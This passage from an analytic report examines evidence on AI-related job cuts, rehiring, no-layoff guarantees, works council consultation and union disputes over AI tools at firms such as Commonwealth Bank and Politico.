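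Payroll records provide better evidence. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) linked a survey of about 4,000 Danish firms to monthly employment records. It compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. After two years, the adopters employed about 8% fewer people than expected from their earlier growth. The whole difference came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and the reduction mainly affected people under 30 and the highly educated.

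Firms that adopted AI were larger and more productive from the start, so something other than AI may have slowed their hiring, though Bonin and colleagues allowed for each firm's earlier trend. Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on employment in Denmark as a whole, perhaps because young people found work elsewhere. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in employment at European firms that adopted AI, and a 4% rise in productivity. The two studies use different methods and cover different countries, and their disagreement is unresolved.

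The time workers save with AI may not bring them higher pay or shorter hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations through December 2024 and found that using chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. Aldasoro and colleagues found higher wages at firms that use AI, but those firms may have paid more before they adopted it.

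An employer may also keep people only until it trusts the software. Petzlberger (2026) describes an Austrian insurer, from OECD case studies published in 2023, that kept staff who could index documents by hand as a backup until its AI had proved reliable. The insurer expected to need them less the longer the system ran without trouble. The absence of layoffs in the first year is therefore weak evidence that jobs will be safe in the third.

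### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service roles because a new AI voice bot was answering calls. These roles made up half of a round of 90 job cuts, according to the Cootamundra Herald. Information Age reports that the bank said technology can change some roles and that it would review the skills it needed.

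The bank claimed that the bot was reducing calls. But staff told their union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. It said it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" in its assessment and that the roles "were not redundant", according to techpartner.news' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It apologised and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. The conflict continued, with the Finance Sector Union still collecting members' accounts of higher workloads and offshoring for a hearing four days later.

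The plan looks weak even on the bank's own forecast that the bot would remove 2,000 calls a week, reported by The Market Online. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each call would have to take about 51 minutes for the bot to save 45 jobs. At ten minutes a call, it would save about nine. The 45 people may have done other work too, but someone should have done this calculation before July. Neither side seems to have published the call figures, though the bank's admission makes the union's account easier to believe.

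Nobody knows how common such reversals are. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reports the research firm Forrester's claim that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. The article doesn't give the sample size or the question, and Forrester sells the full report only to clients. The other widely repeated number comes from Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, which forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs in 2026 but gives no count of actual rehiring. Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at lower pay. If that is right, Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, is correct that workers suffer for the employer's mistake. The 45 workers at Commonwealth Bank did better, because they had a union and the bank reversed the cuts within weeks.

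### Five steps before anyone has to leave

An employer that does need less labour should go through these steps in order:

1. **Early notice.** American federal law generally requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs, which is too short to train a clerk for a technical job. Six months is more useful. Managers should give the news in person. At National Australia Bank, an automated email to more than 400 staff revealed whose voluntary redundancy the bank had accepted before managers had told them, the Finance Sector Union reports.
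2. **A redeployment search.** HR lists every vacancy the affected people could fill within about six months and offers it to them before advertising it outside. They keep their present pay for at least a year and can still choose severance if the new job doesn't work out after a trial.
3. **Paid retraining for a named job.** The offer states the job, its pay and the start date. If twenty people train for three vacancies, seventeen of them have only taken a course. The retraining in the New York Fed's survey mostly helps people do their present jobs with AI, so it shouldn't count as redeployment.
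4. **Protected entry-level posts.** The employer commits to a number of beginners each year and reports whether it hired them.
5. **Severance.** The employer asks for volunteers first, but keeps the right to refuse the last person who can do the work by hand. In Germany, a works council can usually demand a social plan, an agreement on compensation, when the employer makes large cuts.

The first four steps would be enough at the billing desk. With 15% of clerks leaving each year, about two jobs come free, four times the half job the agent saves. The company should fill at least one of them with a beginner, though it may be tempted to fill neither. Leaving both empty would spare its current clerks, as at the Danish firms that hired fewer young people, but the desk would have no beginners.

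Employers can't judge the decline in entry-level jobs from their own figures alone, because those figures cover only part of the market. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report that participants in a Brussels workshop put junior vacancies among the four most important numbers for Europe to track. The decline isn't universal, as Singapore's entry-level openings for professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026, according to Wu and colleagues.

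### A presumption against AI layoffs

*Elevate Before You Eliminate* (2026), a position paper from April, proposes a stricter standard. It starts from a rebuttable presumption, which means that a layoff blamed on AI counts as unjustified until the employer proves otherwise. The presumption also covers cuts that pay for AI investment. To overcome it, the employer has to:

- show task by task what the AI does reliably, which exceptions it creates and who answers for errors
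- train the affected workers in paid time
- offer routes into neighbouring jobs with wages protected
- redesign junior roles instead of removing them
- consult frontline workers
- disclose how the cuts finance AI and which alternatives it considered.

A job contains more than the tasks AI can take over. When AI writes the first draft, people may spend more time on judgement, exceptions and coordination, and some new tasks appear. The paper compares the routine hours that AI releases (*R*) with the hours of new or expanded human work (*N*). It defines a role's "elevation space" as the smaller of *R* and *N*, and its "displacement pressure" as *R* − *N*, or zero if *N* is larger. An employer should try to raise *N* by redesigning the job before concluding that anyone is redundant.

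Suppose the agent drafts all 280 routine replies and frees 42 hours. Clerks spend 14 hours checking drafts, 12 more on difficult disputes and 4 on updating the agent's rules. *N* is then 30 hours, and the displacement pressure is 12 hours.

The formula is flawed because it counts checking the AI's output as elevated work. If the agent were so bad that each check took nine minutes, checking would fill all 42 hours and the displacement pressure would fall to zero, even though the clerks' jobs would be miserable. The paper lists review time separately as a burden, so the problem would show up in an honest report, but an employer shouldn't rely on the formula alone.

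The obvious objection is that the presumption preserves uncompetitive jobs. A rival that cuts jobs faster can charge less, and the slower firm may eventually dismiss everyone. The paper concedes that narrow, standardised work, such as simple question-and-answer queues, may leave little to redesign, and there it recommends severance and outside help instead of preserving the job. An employer can also rebut the presumption when a product line closes or when its finances are too weak for a long transition. For other work, the paper argues that experienced staff hold knowledge a firm needs when its AI fails. It cites the chief executive of Klarna, the payments company, who cut customer service and later said the cuts may have gone too far, too soon.

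How much the objection matters depends on what it costs to keep surplus staff. Keeping the billing desk's 12 surplus hours for six months costs about $12,500, which is cheap insurance against a repeat of what happened at Commonwealth Bank. Keeping 200 surplus people in a 300-person queue for the same period costs about $8.3 million, which a firm with thin margins might not survive. The presumption therefore needs a time limit, perhaps three months for standardised work and a year for jobs with more discretion. Someone other than the manager who wants the saving, such as the governing group or the works council, also needs to judge whether it applies.

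The paper also cites economic theory in which competition pushes firms to automate more than is good for everyone. This supports a law more than a voluntary rule, because a firm that limits automation on its own bears the cost while its rivals automate.

To find the money, it suggests investing more slowly, not replacing people who leave, using fewer contractors and keeping part of the gains in a reserve for training and wage protection. The reserve is a good idea, but leaving posts empty hurts young applicants, whom the junior-role rule is meant to protect, and cutting contractors shifts the losses to people with fewer rights. An employer should count both groups when it claims to have avoided layoffs.

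No employer seems to have tested the whole proposal yet. The paper describes evidence that would count against it, such as firms that cut first doing better over time on both productivity and resilience.

### Why workers keep quiet about what could be automated

Cutting jobs first also removes the people who know which steps are safe to automate, as *Elevate Before You Eliminate* points out. Even the threat of cuts can cause a similar loss, because workers who fear displacement have a good reason to keep their shortcuts private, as Taylor's machinists did. Goodger and Wierzbicka report that 41% of European workers who use AI are somewhat or very concerned that it will displace them at work.

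Suppose a clerk knows a rule that would let the agent save another five hours a week, worth about $10,400 a year to the company. The clerk thinks that revealing it would raise the risk of losing the job by five percentage points, and that losing the job would cost $30,000 in pay before the next one. That is an expected loss of $1,500. If the company shares half the gain among the twelve clerks, each gets $433, so the clerk is still better off keeping quiet. A job guarantee would remove the expected loss, and then even a small share of the gain would make the clerk better off revealing the rule.

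The guarantee should state that nobody will lose their job or take a pay cut because of the new workflow for a set period, such as two years. The company can't promise that jobs will be safe from a recession. The guarantee should be in a contract that workers can enforce, as with the older job-security agreement at Kaiser Permanente, because a manager's promise may lapse when the manager leaves. A long record without layoffs also helps. The syrup maker Torani has gone 103 years without one, according to Stan. The company should renew the guarantee well before it expires, because otherwise the clerks will start holding back their best ideas until after the deadline.

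Gain-sharing pays workers part of a measured saving. It needs a rule that stops the bonus if errors rise, and a baseline that stays fixed for the agreed period. Without a fixed baseline, the company can make this year's improvement next year's target. Piece-rate workers learned to slow down for this reason. Paying the whole team is usually fairer than paying the person who first reported a shortcut, since several people probably worked it out together.

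The two promises are hard to keep at the same time. If nobody leaves, the payroll doesn't fall, and the 19 hours produce no cash to share unless they reduce overtime or bring in revenue. The company can solve this by giving clerks time off instead of cash. Half the saving would give each clerk about four hours off every five weeks.

The best-known evidence that no-layoff guarantees work comes from car manufacturing. General Motors and Toyota ran a joint plant in California, NUMMI, from 1984, and its union contract promised no layoffs unless severe conditions threatened the company's survival. Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) describes how teams of workers there timed their own jobs with stopwatches and rewrote the methods. The plant soon became about twice as productive as the General Motors factory it replaced, with mostly the same workers. But its training, teams and management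 also changed, so the guarantee can't explain all of the gain. The example may also apply less well to AI, because a faster assembly line still needed people at every station, whereas an AI agent may take over the whole task.

An employer with many teams could test the idea by offering the guarantee to a random half of them before the mapping begins, then counting how many usable shortcuts each half reports. The employer would have to honor the guarantee, and should extend it to the other half when the test ends.

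## Whether these programmes protect worker agency

An employer could follow every step so far and still leave its workers with no more influence than before. At the billing desk, a written rule that clerks may overrule the AI agent is only a policy. Clerks' survey answers about whether they feel free to overrule it measure perception. The outcome is how often they overrule it and whether their decisions stand. Research on worker voice and AI covers many policies and perceptions but very few outcomes. For example, the safeguards that managers reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* mostly show that a policy exists.

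The evidence also varies across the four parts of worker agency:

| Part of worker agency | Most relevant evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A say before decisions | German works councils' accounts of when managers involve them | Reported practice |
| Discretion in daily work | Managers' and works councils' views of how AI affects it | Perception |
| Power to challenge | An arbitration over two AI tools at Politico | An outcome, in one case |
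| Keeping and building skill | Trials with doctors and programmers | Outcomes of using AI, but not of having a say |

The skill trials measured what people could do without AI, which is better evidence than most of the rest. But none compared workers who had helped design the workflow with workers who hadn't, so they can't show whether helping to design it protects workers' skills.

### A simulated system in three German firms

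The closest thing to a direct test of consultation is a laboratory experiment that the OECD ran with workers in three German manufacturing firms, described in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system, so no real shift or appraisal depended on it, and altered it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted each other and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

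Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on the participants' own judgements of the design. Suppose a system assigns a new task every ten minutes, and the group agrees to let workers choose the order of their tasks within each hour. Everyone in the group may believe that output will hold up, but the firm won't know until it has run the system for a few months.

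The setting also made agreement easier than it would be in most workplaces. Nobody had signed a contract with a vendor or promised savings to the finance department. German managers are used to negotiating over such systems, because a works council must consent to technology that can monitor staff. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries, to substantiate the findings.

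The experiment shows that the two sides' interests need not conflict on every point. An employer could copy the method cheaply by letting a dozen staff and two managers try several settings on last month's orders before it buys scheduling software. It would then have to measure output and strain in a real pilot.

### What German managers and works councils report

The Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin, surveyed firms about AI in 2024 and 2025. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on 440 firms in 2025, up from 385 the year before. All had a works council and at least 50 employees. The survey team interviewed a manager in every firm and a works council member, usually the chair, in 233 of them. It questioned 160 firms in both years. Having answers from both managers and works councils is rare and useful, but the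 sample can't show what happens in firms without a works council.

In 2025, 53% of works councils said that management always or regularly involved them when it introduced new technology. Only 35% said the same about planning, when the important design decisions are made. *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) reported a planning figure of 40% in the first survey. The drop is not statistically significant, but there is no sign that managers are involving works councils earlier. German law gives all of these works councils the right to information and consultation during planning, but about two thirds apparently don't get it regularly.

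Works councils are better equipped than they were. The share that said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%, and half had done something to build their own expertise, up from 30%. The number of firms with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31, and from 2 to 12 among those surveyed twice. This is real progress, but counting agreements doesn't measure how much they protect workers. An agreement that bans individual rankings would count the same as one that promises a training day.

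Among works councils, 28% reported disputes with management over what counts as AI. The classification matters because the law presumes that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. If management calls the product "analytics", the works council may first have to prove that it needs one.

In the German edition, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, 37% of works councils thought AI somewhat reduced employees' freedom to decide, compared with 28% of managers. Works councils were also more likely to see a moderate rise in work intensity (27% against 19%). Employees themselves were not surveyed, so it is unclear whose view is more accurate.

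The institute's reports don't show that early involvement protects workers from heavier workloads, which would be the panel's most widely useful result. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* nevertheless reports that employees complain much less about stressful intensification where management involves the works council from the outset, which it says happens in about 53% of cases. But the interviews were with managers and works council members, not employees, and the 53% refers to the introduction of technology, not to the planning before it.

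The reports do show a link between regular works council involvement and staff acceptance of AI. In the first survey, 24% of managers in firms that regularly involved the works council rated acceptance as low, compared with 38% elsewhere. Works councils gave higher figures, 36% and 47%, with a similar gap. However, the labels for managers and works councils may have been swapped, because the later report describes works councils as the more optimistic group in the same 2024 survey. Acceptance is also an uncertain measure of agency, since workers may accept a tool because they helped to shape it or because they have given up objecting.

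Managers whose firms had gained productivity from AI also told the researchers what they did with the gain. They could agree with several answers:

| Use of the gain | Share of managers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More demanding jobs | 68% |
| Lower work intensity | 47% |
| Savings on staff | 40% |
| More breaks | Just over a tenth |

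Krzywdzinski and Wotschack conclude that it is wrong to equate productivity gains with job cuts. That seems right, though two in five firms is a lot. The overtime figure is the most encouraging for workers. It is also the easiest to check, since every firm has payroll records, but the survey asked managers for their opinions instead.

Another German survey found more positive views of AI's effect on workload. Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong (2026), in *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?*, used answers from works councils and their public-sector equivalents in about 3,700 workplaces in 2023 and again in 2025. In private workplaces that had introduced AI, about a third of works councils thought it had reduced workload and half as many thought it had increased workload, according to Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter of the union-linked foundation behind the survey. In the public sector, about as many reported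 a reduction as an increase. Only about a tenth of the private workplaces had introduced AI, so the private-sector results come from a few hundred workplaces at most.

Pusch and colleagues suspect that AI affects jobs differently where works councils help to shape its introduction. Every workplace in their survey has worker representation, so they cannot compare these workplaces with ones that lack it, and they leave open whether the results apply elsewhere.

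### Why consulting firms may treat staff well anyway

A firm with steady profits and patient managers has time to ask its staff about a new tool, and it can also let them go home on time. A firm that is losing customers may do neither. A researcher who compares the two will attribute the difference in working hours to consultation, when the difference in profits caused it.

The first Weizenbaum survey shows signs of this. Regular involvement was somewhat more common in larger firms and in information, finance and technical services. Krzywdzinski also thinks long-standing traditions between managers and works councils play a large part. Nearly two thirds of firms that regularly involved the works council also regularly involved employees directly, compared with about 40% of other firms.

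Cause and effect could also be reversed, if managers invited the works council to discuss harmless translation software but did not tell it about a tool that ranks staff. Krzywdzinski found that the area in which a firm used AI made little difference to involvement, so this is probably a smaller problem than the general quality of management.

The OECD's worker surveys have the same weakness. The first round, in early 2022, covered over 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* reports that four in five workers who used AI said it improved their performance and three in five said they enjoyed work more. *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. But workers reported these outcomes themselves, and a well-run firm would probably score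 high on training, consultation and outcomes.

Those surveys came before ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but one result still matters because workplaces collect far more data today. Among finance workers who said their employer's AI collected data about them or their work, 62% felt more pressure to perform, and 58% worried that the data would lead to biased decisions against them. The OECD's *AI and work* gives slightly lower figures for manufacturing. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers across 13 countries, and published a first policy brief on 1 December. The larger sample will give more precise answers, but it won't by itself separate the effect of consultation from that of good management.

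### A better comparison, with an uncomfortable result

Workplace size thresholds offer a way around the problem. In many European countries, staff gain the right to a representative body once their workplace reaches a certain size. If the threshold is 50, a workplace with 52 employees should be much like one with 48, except that it is more likely to have representatives. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) used such thresholds to study digital monitoring, with 2019 data on more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 countries.

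One study found that employee representation made employers more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance, contrary to the expectation that a works council would prevent such monitoring.

Burdin and colleagues explain this with a model of an employer who adopts monitoring only if it raises profit. Monitoring makes it easier to catch and punish low effort, but workers resent being watched and become less committed. Worker representatives limit how managers can use the data for punishment, which makes monitoring less valuable to the employer. They also make workers trust monitoring more, so it reduces commitment less.

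Suppose monitoring costs a firm $30,000. Without representatives, it gains $100,000 from discipline but loses $80,000 to resentment, so the firm is $10,000 worse off and doesn't buy it. With representatives, the gain from discipline falls to $60,000 but the loss to resentment falls to $20,000. The firm now comes out $10,000 ahead and buys the system. (The numbers are invented, and the full model also lets monitoring improve how the firm organises work.)

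On this account, workers face more monitoring but of a gentler kind, though the gentleness is an assumption of the model. The survey recorded whether a workplace used monitoring, not what managers did with the data or how workers fared, so the result would look the same if representatives had protected nobody and merely made monitoring seem respectable.

Some related research supports the more favourable reading. Burdin and colleagues cite a study by Grund and colleagues in which works councils increased the use of formal appraisals and raised job satisfaction. They also cite two German studies in which workers exposed to automation got extra training and moved to more skilled tasks in the same firm. These findings are not about today's AI, and Germany's institutions differ from other countries' in several ways. The quasi-experimental evidence shows at most that representation doesn't stop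 employers from adopting monitoring. It is still unclear whether representation makes the monitoring fairer.

### What workers got when they enforced their rights

Disputes provide a different kind of evidence, because someone has to decide who was right. They are also a biased sample, since they leave out conflicts that were settled informally, such as when a manager drops a tool after a phone call from the union.

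The clearest case is Politico, the American news company. Its journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing any new AI tool that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico nevertheless put AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its homepage without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports, which no editor reviewed.

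The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's terms on notice, bargaining and oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The ruling didn't settle the remedy, which the two sides negotiated for months. In May 2026, NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that Politico would close the report tool and never revive the summaries.

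This outcome is stronger than most AI clauses could produce, but it came slowly. The convention lasted four days, the ruling took 15 months and the remedy about 21. The union's announcement mentions no payment to the journalists whose bylined work the reports cited. If the contract had barred Politico from using a disputed tool until the arbitrator decided, the delay would have hurt Politico instead of its staff.

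Most of the public information about the ruling comes from the union, which won the case, and Press Gazette also relies on the union's summary of the findings. However, the two tools are gone, which an outsider can easily confirm.

The arbitrator also remarked that AI, as Politico had used it, couldn't match the accuracy of human journalists. That remark will become outdated because it concerns tools from 2024, but the part of the ruling about notice would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake.

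The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. Ontario hospital workers can't legally strike, so when talks fail, a board sets the terms of the new contract. In an award dated 17 August 2026, covering 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals, the board refused the union's request. It considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

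Nobody had accused the hospitals of breaking a rule, so the union could not win a remedy. It can at least quote the board if a hospital later claims that the old article doesn't cover AI. But such articles often apply only to changes that significantly affect staff, and a hospital may decide that software that only recommends a shift pattern has no such effect. The award also came more than 16 months into a two-year agreement, so the union will be bargaining again within months.

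In British Columbia, employers in several industries have flatly refused to bargain with unions over AI, according to a union federation official quoted in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026). The teachers' union says its employer wouldn't even discuss a committee.

The best-documented refusal is at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where the faculty and staff association has 1,800 members. It made three proposals in the bargaining that began in October 2025:

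- add AI to the contract's existing language on technological change, with principles to prevent harm to staff
- set up a joint committee on AI
- disclose any AI surveillance or tracking tools, and have a person review any AI decision on hiring or discipline.

The institute accepted none of the three proposals. Its vice-president for people, Chris Hudson, argued that AI changes too fast for the two sides to agree on wording, and pointed out that the institute already had an AI council made up of leaders from various levels. The association thought the argument weak, but AI wasn't its top priority and it didn't want to hold up the settlement. The members ratified a contract without the proposals in May 2026.

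Hudson is right that a clause that named particular products or banned a particular technique could be useless within a year, but the association's proposals didn't depend on what AI can do. A duty to disclose tracking software works as well for next year's product as for this year's. The province's film technicians have had AI terms since 2025, based on wording that other locals won in 2023. Their representative says the language still holds up but needs an overhaul. Their employers must consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and workers aren't liable if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright.

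More than 6,100 University of Toronto staff were ready to strike in autumn 2026, mainly over job security. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that they won better job protection and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect staff data, have people review employment decisions, offer training and monitor how AI changes administrative work, but it contains no outright protections.

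| Dispute | What workers got on AI | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Two tools shut down | About 21 months from the first grievance |
| Ontario hospitals | No new clause, but a broad reading of the old one | Award more than 16 months into a 24-month contract |
| British Columbia Institute of Technology | Nothing | About seven months of bargaining |
| University of Toronto | A letter of intent | About three months, and a strike threat |

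In the four cases, only the Politico journalists got a system stopped, and only they already had a dated, enforceable clause. Four cases are far too few to prove that the clause caused this outcome, but it is hard to see how the journalists would have won without it.

### Programmes without a union

No published evaluation seems to have measured worker agency in a voluntary programme at a company without a union or works council. The accounts from IBM and EXL come from company leaders. Partnership on AI's guidelines and the workflow record are proposals, and nobody has yet reported whether workers gained influence from them. Voluntary programmes may still work, but people have only the employer's word when it claims success.

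Better evidence wouldn't be expensive to collect. A company with 20 call centres could set up worker panels at ten of them, chosen at random, before deciding how to use new software. After a year, it could compare the two groups on how many features changed, how often staff successfully overruled the software and how well beginners work without it. An outside researcher should hold the data, because the company would be tempted to publish only a good result.

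The best argument for voluntary programmes is that most workers have nothing else, since few American private-sector employees belong to a union and few German workplaces have a works council. If scoring software sets a call agent an unfair target, a willing manager can fix it within a week, without waiting for a union election or a new law. Among the German firms that didn't regularly involve the works council, about 40% still regularly involved employees directly.

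Critics say these programmes make management's decisions look legitimate without giving workers any power over them. Once management has run a survey and set up a committee, it can say it consulted its staff, whatever the staff said. In British Columbia, for example, the institute cited its own AI council when it explained why binding AI terms didn't belong in the contract. The council was voluntary and had no apparent place for the union.

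American labour law has addressed this charge since 1935, when Congress banned employers from dominating or supporting organisations that deal with them on behalf of staff. In 1992 the labour board applied the ban to Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts, and ordered it to disband its employee committees. The company had set up the committees to discuss matters such as attendance bonuses and had chosen their topics. An American employer without a union should therefore get legal advice before it creates a panel to negotiate over call scores or discipline. Asking individuals for their views is much safer, but gives them less influence.

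Both sides are partly right. Opposing voluntary programmes on principle would leave workers who have no other channel, such as the call agent, with nothing. But employers shouldn't use these programmes as a reason to refuse something stronger. An employer that means its promises can make them enforceable even without a union, by writing the notice period and the right to a human review into individual employment contracts and paying for an outside arbitrator. Few seem to have done so, which gives workers some reason to doubt the promises.

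### A test for outsiders

A journalist, an investor or a job applicant can't sit in on a company's meetings. But they can ask for three things:

1. **One decision that changed.** The company should be able to show the plan before and after workers objected, with dates. A lower target or a deleted score counts, but a cosmetic change doesn't.
2. **One system that stopped.** Workers' objections must have been the reason. Companies often drop AI for their own reasons, and in the Weizenbaum survey 40 firms had given up an IT application after a pilot and 21 had given up one in HR, often because it didn't deliver what they had hoped.
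3. **One worker's challenge that succeeded.** The company should say how long it took, what the worker got back and whether managers treated that person fairly afterwards.

Someone other than management should confirm each answer, ideally the worker who objected. Politico would pass the second test, but only because an arbitrator ruled against the company. Kaiser Permanente's agreement has not yet produced a public example of any of the three.

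The test can be unfair to small firms that settle such things informally, without written records, and to companies that consult so early that they never have to stop anything. One missing answer after a year therefore proves little. If all three are still missing after two years, and the company has introduced several AI systems in that time, workers probably have little influence.

The outsider would also learn little about discretion or skill from the three questions. To assess them, the outsider would need figures that few employers collect, such as how often clerks overrule the AI agent and how many disputes a beginner can resolve without it.
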